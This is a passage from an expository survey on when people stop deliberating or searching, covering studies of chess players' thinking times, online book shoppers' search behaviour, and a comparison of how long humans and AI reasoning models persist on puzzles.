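Here, a gain four times as large justifies only twice as much thought, and a player with a fifth of the time should think a fifth as long.

The researchers estimated how much using time lowered a player's chance of winning by comparing how often players won from similar positions with different amounts of time left. They did not use thinking times for this estimate, because those were the behaviour it was meant to explain. They estimated that each extra second used lowered the chance of winning by more than the one before, and that using time did more harm when little was left. Real players thought longer when they had more to gain, though each further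 increase in the gain added less thinking time, and they thought longer in slower games, as players responding sensibly to these effects would.

The match is only approximate. To predict average thinking times, the researchers had to assume how long a useful thought takes, so they multiplied Stockfish's computing time by 20,000. Real players also responded less to the time left than the sensible policy would. They moved fastest at the beginning and end of the game, and they moved at different speeds under different time limits even when the position and remaining time were similar. Russek and colleagues suggest that players may learn a typical pace for each time limit and reuse it.

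### Other reasons to think longer

A player who thinks until one move looks clearly better than the rest could produce much of this pattern without estimating any benefit. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022), in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, found signs of such a process in more than 80,000 moves by professional players. Players took about 38 seconds longer when the two best moves were equally good than when the best move was worth a pawn more than the second best. They also took about a minute longer for every ten extra minutes on the clock.

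Their slower moves were worse, however. Each additional minute went with a 2.3-point drop in the chance of playing the best move, or 1.6 points after the researchers allowed for difficulty and time left. When the evidence quickly favours one move, players decide fast and are usually right. A long think often means that the evidence never became clear, so the drop doesn't show that thinking does harm. Adjusting for difficulty can't completely remove this effect, because a position may be hard for a particular player in ways that a chess program doesn't detect.

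Barthelemy (2025), in *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex*, found the same tendency in a small sample of fast games between strong Lichess players, who thought longest when the best two moves were almost equal. More thought would have wasted time if the players knew the moves were almost equal, but it could have been worthwhile if they only suspected it, because one move might have turned out to be much better. The longer thinking times are therefore consistent with players weighing the benefit of more thought against the time it takes, but also with the simpler habit of thinking until one move looks clearly better.

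Players may also have learned which kinds of position deserve time. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) describes a neural network trained to imitate players from the position and the clock. In severe time trouble, players averaged 1.2 seconds a move and the network predicted 1.3, while a version without clock information predicted 3.1. Patterns learned from past games can therefore reproduce at least this part of human timing. Russek and colleagues accept that their results do not show how players decide when to think. Rational metareasoning only requires that players behave roughly as if they weighed benefits against costs, and a learned habit could produce that behavior.

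The measurements also have limits. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026) examined positions that a chess program rates as equal but in which one side does worse in practice. Players on that side spent about 67% longer thinking, so a program's rating can miss much of what makes a position hard for people. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) points out that both players can think while only one clock runs. A player who replies instantly may have worked out the reply during the opponent's turn.

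### Shopping for books

Online shoppers face a search problem like that of Stigler's car buyer. *Testing Models of Consumer Search* (De los Santos, Hortaçsu and Wildenbeest, 2012) used browsing records from 2002 and 2004 to study how people searched before buying a book. The data covered about 15,500 purchases from 15 online bookshops, which the researchers grouped into four stores. In the week before a purchase, 76% of buyers visited only one of these stores.

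In the standard model of sequential search, a shopper knows how prices vary and buys as soon as she finds a price below her threshold. She should therefore buy from the last store she visits, unless she has tried every store she knows. Among buyers who visited two or more stores, 35% went back to an earlier one to buy. Of these buyers, 45% had not visited, during that search, all the stores they were known to have used before. Their purchases contradict the model, but make up only about 4% of all purchases.

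A shopper who expects cheap copies elsewhere but finds none may conclude that low prices are rarer than she thought, which gives her good reason to return to a store she had passed over. In an earlier version of the study, De los Santos, Hortaçsu and Wildenbeest (2009) showed that a sequential model with this kind of learning can explain such returns.

If people search sequentially, a high first price should also make them more likely to look elsewhere. To test this, the economists compared purchases for which they had prices from both Amazon and Barnes & Noble. The first store had the lower or equal price in 64% of purchases where the buyer visited only that store, and in 62% where the buyer visited both. The first price therefore seemed to make no difference to whether buyers kept looking. The economists found the same when they allowed for store preferences by testing whether buyers looked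 further when a store charged more than usual for a book.

Both results fit better with Stigler's original calculation, in which the buyer fixes the number of stores in advance. Deciding after each visit whether to continue would have saved little here. Buyers paid an average of only $2.60 more than the lowest price at any store. Once a shopper has found the right edition, she can paste its ISBN into another store's website, so checking a second store takes little extra effort.

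The evidence that people visit a fixed number of stores is mostly a failure to find an effect of price. The records contained only the prices people paid, so for the other stores the economists used the most recent price another customer had paid, on average about 11 days old. Errors in these prices would make a real effect harder to see. The test was also imprecise for the people most likely to compare stores. Among 649 purchases by people who had previously visited several stores before buying, a lower or equal first price reduced the chance of visiting the second store by an estimated 5.5 percentage points, but the true figure could plausibly be anything from a 13.5-point fall to a 2.5-point rise.

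Someone who always buys from Amazon also fits the fixed-number model, though she may never have decided how many stores to visit. She could equally be a satisficer whose standard is so lenient that nearly every Amazon price meets it.

The results therefore limit where the stopping thresholds found in the laboratory apply, but do not refute them. In the treasure hunt, the boxes differed only in how many gems they held, so what players found in each box gave them a strong reason to stop or go on, and they usually took the last box they had opened. Among shoppers who visited more than one store, 65% bought from the last one, but most of them visited only two, so about half would have done so by chance. When options differ little and people already have a favourite, a habit such as "check Amazon, and perhaps one other" may work almost as well as a threshold and take less thought.

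### Giving up on puzzles

A player or shopper eventually has to move or buy, but someone working on a puzzle can give up. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared how much effort people and six AI reasoning models from 2025 put into the same problems. These models write out intermediate steps before answering. Wang measured people's effort in seconds and the models' effort by the length of this text.

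The main data came from 400 visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule and fill in a grid. Puzzles that took people longer also tended to produce longer text from the models, but the correlations were weak (0.16 to 0.30). A clearer difference appeared when Wang compared successful and failed attempts at the same problem:

| Type of problem | Successful human attempts, compared with failed ones | Successful model attempts, compared with failed ones |
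|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | 27% longer | 21% shorter |
| Everyday physical and social reasoning | 11% longer (not statistically significant) | 28% shorter |
| Relations between items | 52% longer | 36% longer |

On the visual puzzles, people who failed had often stopped early, while the models tended to write more when they failed. Among attempts of the same length, the models' failed ones also contained more expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "hmm". On the third type of problem, however, successful attempts were longer for both people and models.

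Some people worked hard on the visual puzzles and still failed. Among failed attempts, the quickest quarter had a median of 16 changes to the grid and the slowest quarter had 79. Part of the human pattern may arise because a correct answer requires a complete grid, whereas people can submit a wrong one at any stage. When Wang allowed for the number of changes, the relationship between time and success was about half as strong.

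Wang argues that failing quickly can follow from a sensible judgement about the value of computation, even if it looks like laziness. Someone who has run out of ideas may think progress so unlikely that another minute is not worth the effort, even though stopping means certain failure. A model might continue because it overestimates the chance of progress, or because its training rewarded long answers for reasons unrelated to correctness.

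This explanation is reasonable, but Wang had no record of what people expected or how much they wanted to succeed. The data also don't identify participants, so the people who worked longer on a puzzle may have been more motivated or more skilled. In that case, the people who stopped early might have been right to stop, or might have solved the puzzle with a little more effort.

Wang proposes testing whether longer work helps the models by running the same model many times on each problem, with randomly chosen limits on how much it can write. If accuracy rises with the limit, persistence is useful even though some long attempts fail. If accuracy levels off while the text keeps growing, the extra text is mostly wasted. Wang cites a study by Vankov and colleagues in which more reasoning effort hardly changed accuracy in five of six tasks.

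Testing whether people give up at the right time would require a different experiment. Researchers could wait until someone wants to stop, ask her to estimate her chance of solving the puzzle in the next few minutes, and then randomly either let her stop or pay her to continue. If those who continued rarely succeeded, giving up was probably sensible. If they often succeeded but had expected to fail, they had misjudged their chances. If they had expected to succeed and still wanted to stop, they must have thought the solution was not worth the effort.

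### Goals, selection and inferred costs

Researchers who use records of everyday behaviour have to guess what people want. The chess study treats winning as the goal, but someone playing for fun may spend longer on an interesting position than on a decisive one. Among book buyers who visited more than one store, about 36% did not buy from the cheapest store they visited. They may have cared more about delivery or trust than price, so judging them on price alone could make their searches look worse than they were.

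Lichess players also choose whether to play one-minute or ten-minute games, and those who prefer fast games may be quick movers anyway. This could be why players moved at different speeds under different time limits even with the same time left. Similarly, learning when to think may make people stronger players, or people who judge this well may be more likely to become strong. The estimated effect of having less time on the clock may also be partly wrong, because a player who is short of time may already have been struggling and might have lost anyway.

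Estimates of search costs depend heavily on the model, as they did in the treasure hunt. According to *Returns to Consumer Search*, the economists Hong and Shum used online prices to estimate a typical buyer's cost of checking one more price for a book. The estimate was $2.32 in a model where buyers fix the number of stores in advance, and $29.40 in one where they decide after each store whether to continue.

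De los Santos and colleagues estimated that visiting a store costs a shopper $1.35 on average if shoppers already know everything about the store except its price, and $4.14 if they also discover other things by visiting, though the second estimate was based on fewer purchases. A visit that didn't end in a purchase lasted about 12 minutes, so the estimates are equivalent to roughly $7 and $21 per hour of a shopper's time. Both rates are believable, so we can't tell which model is right from plausibility alone.

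In *Search with Learning*, a later study of electronics purchases, the same economists calculated a range of search costs that would make each shopper's behaviour rational. These estimates help predict how shoppers will respond to prices, but they can't test whether shoppers search rationally, because the calculation assumes that they do.
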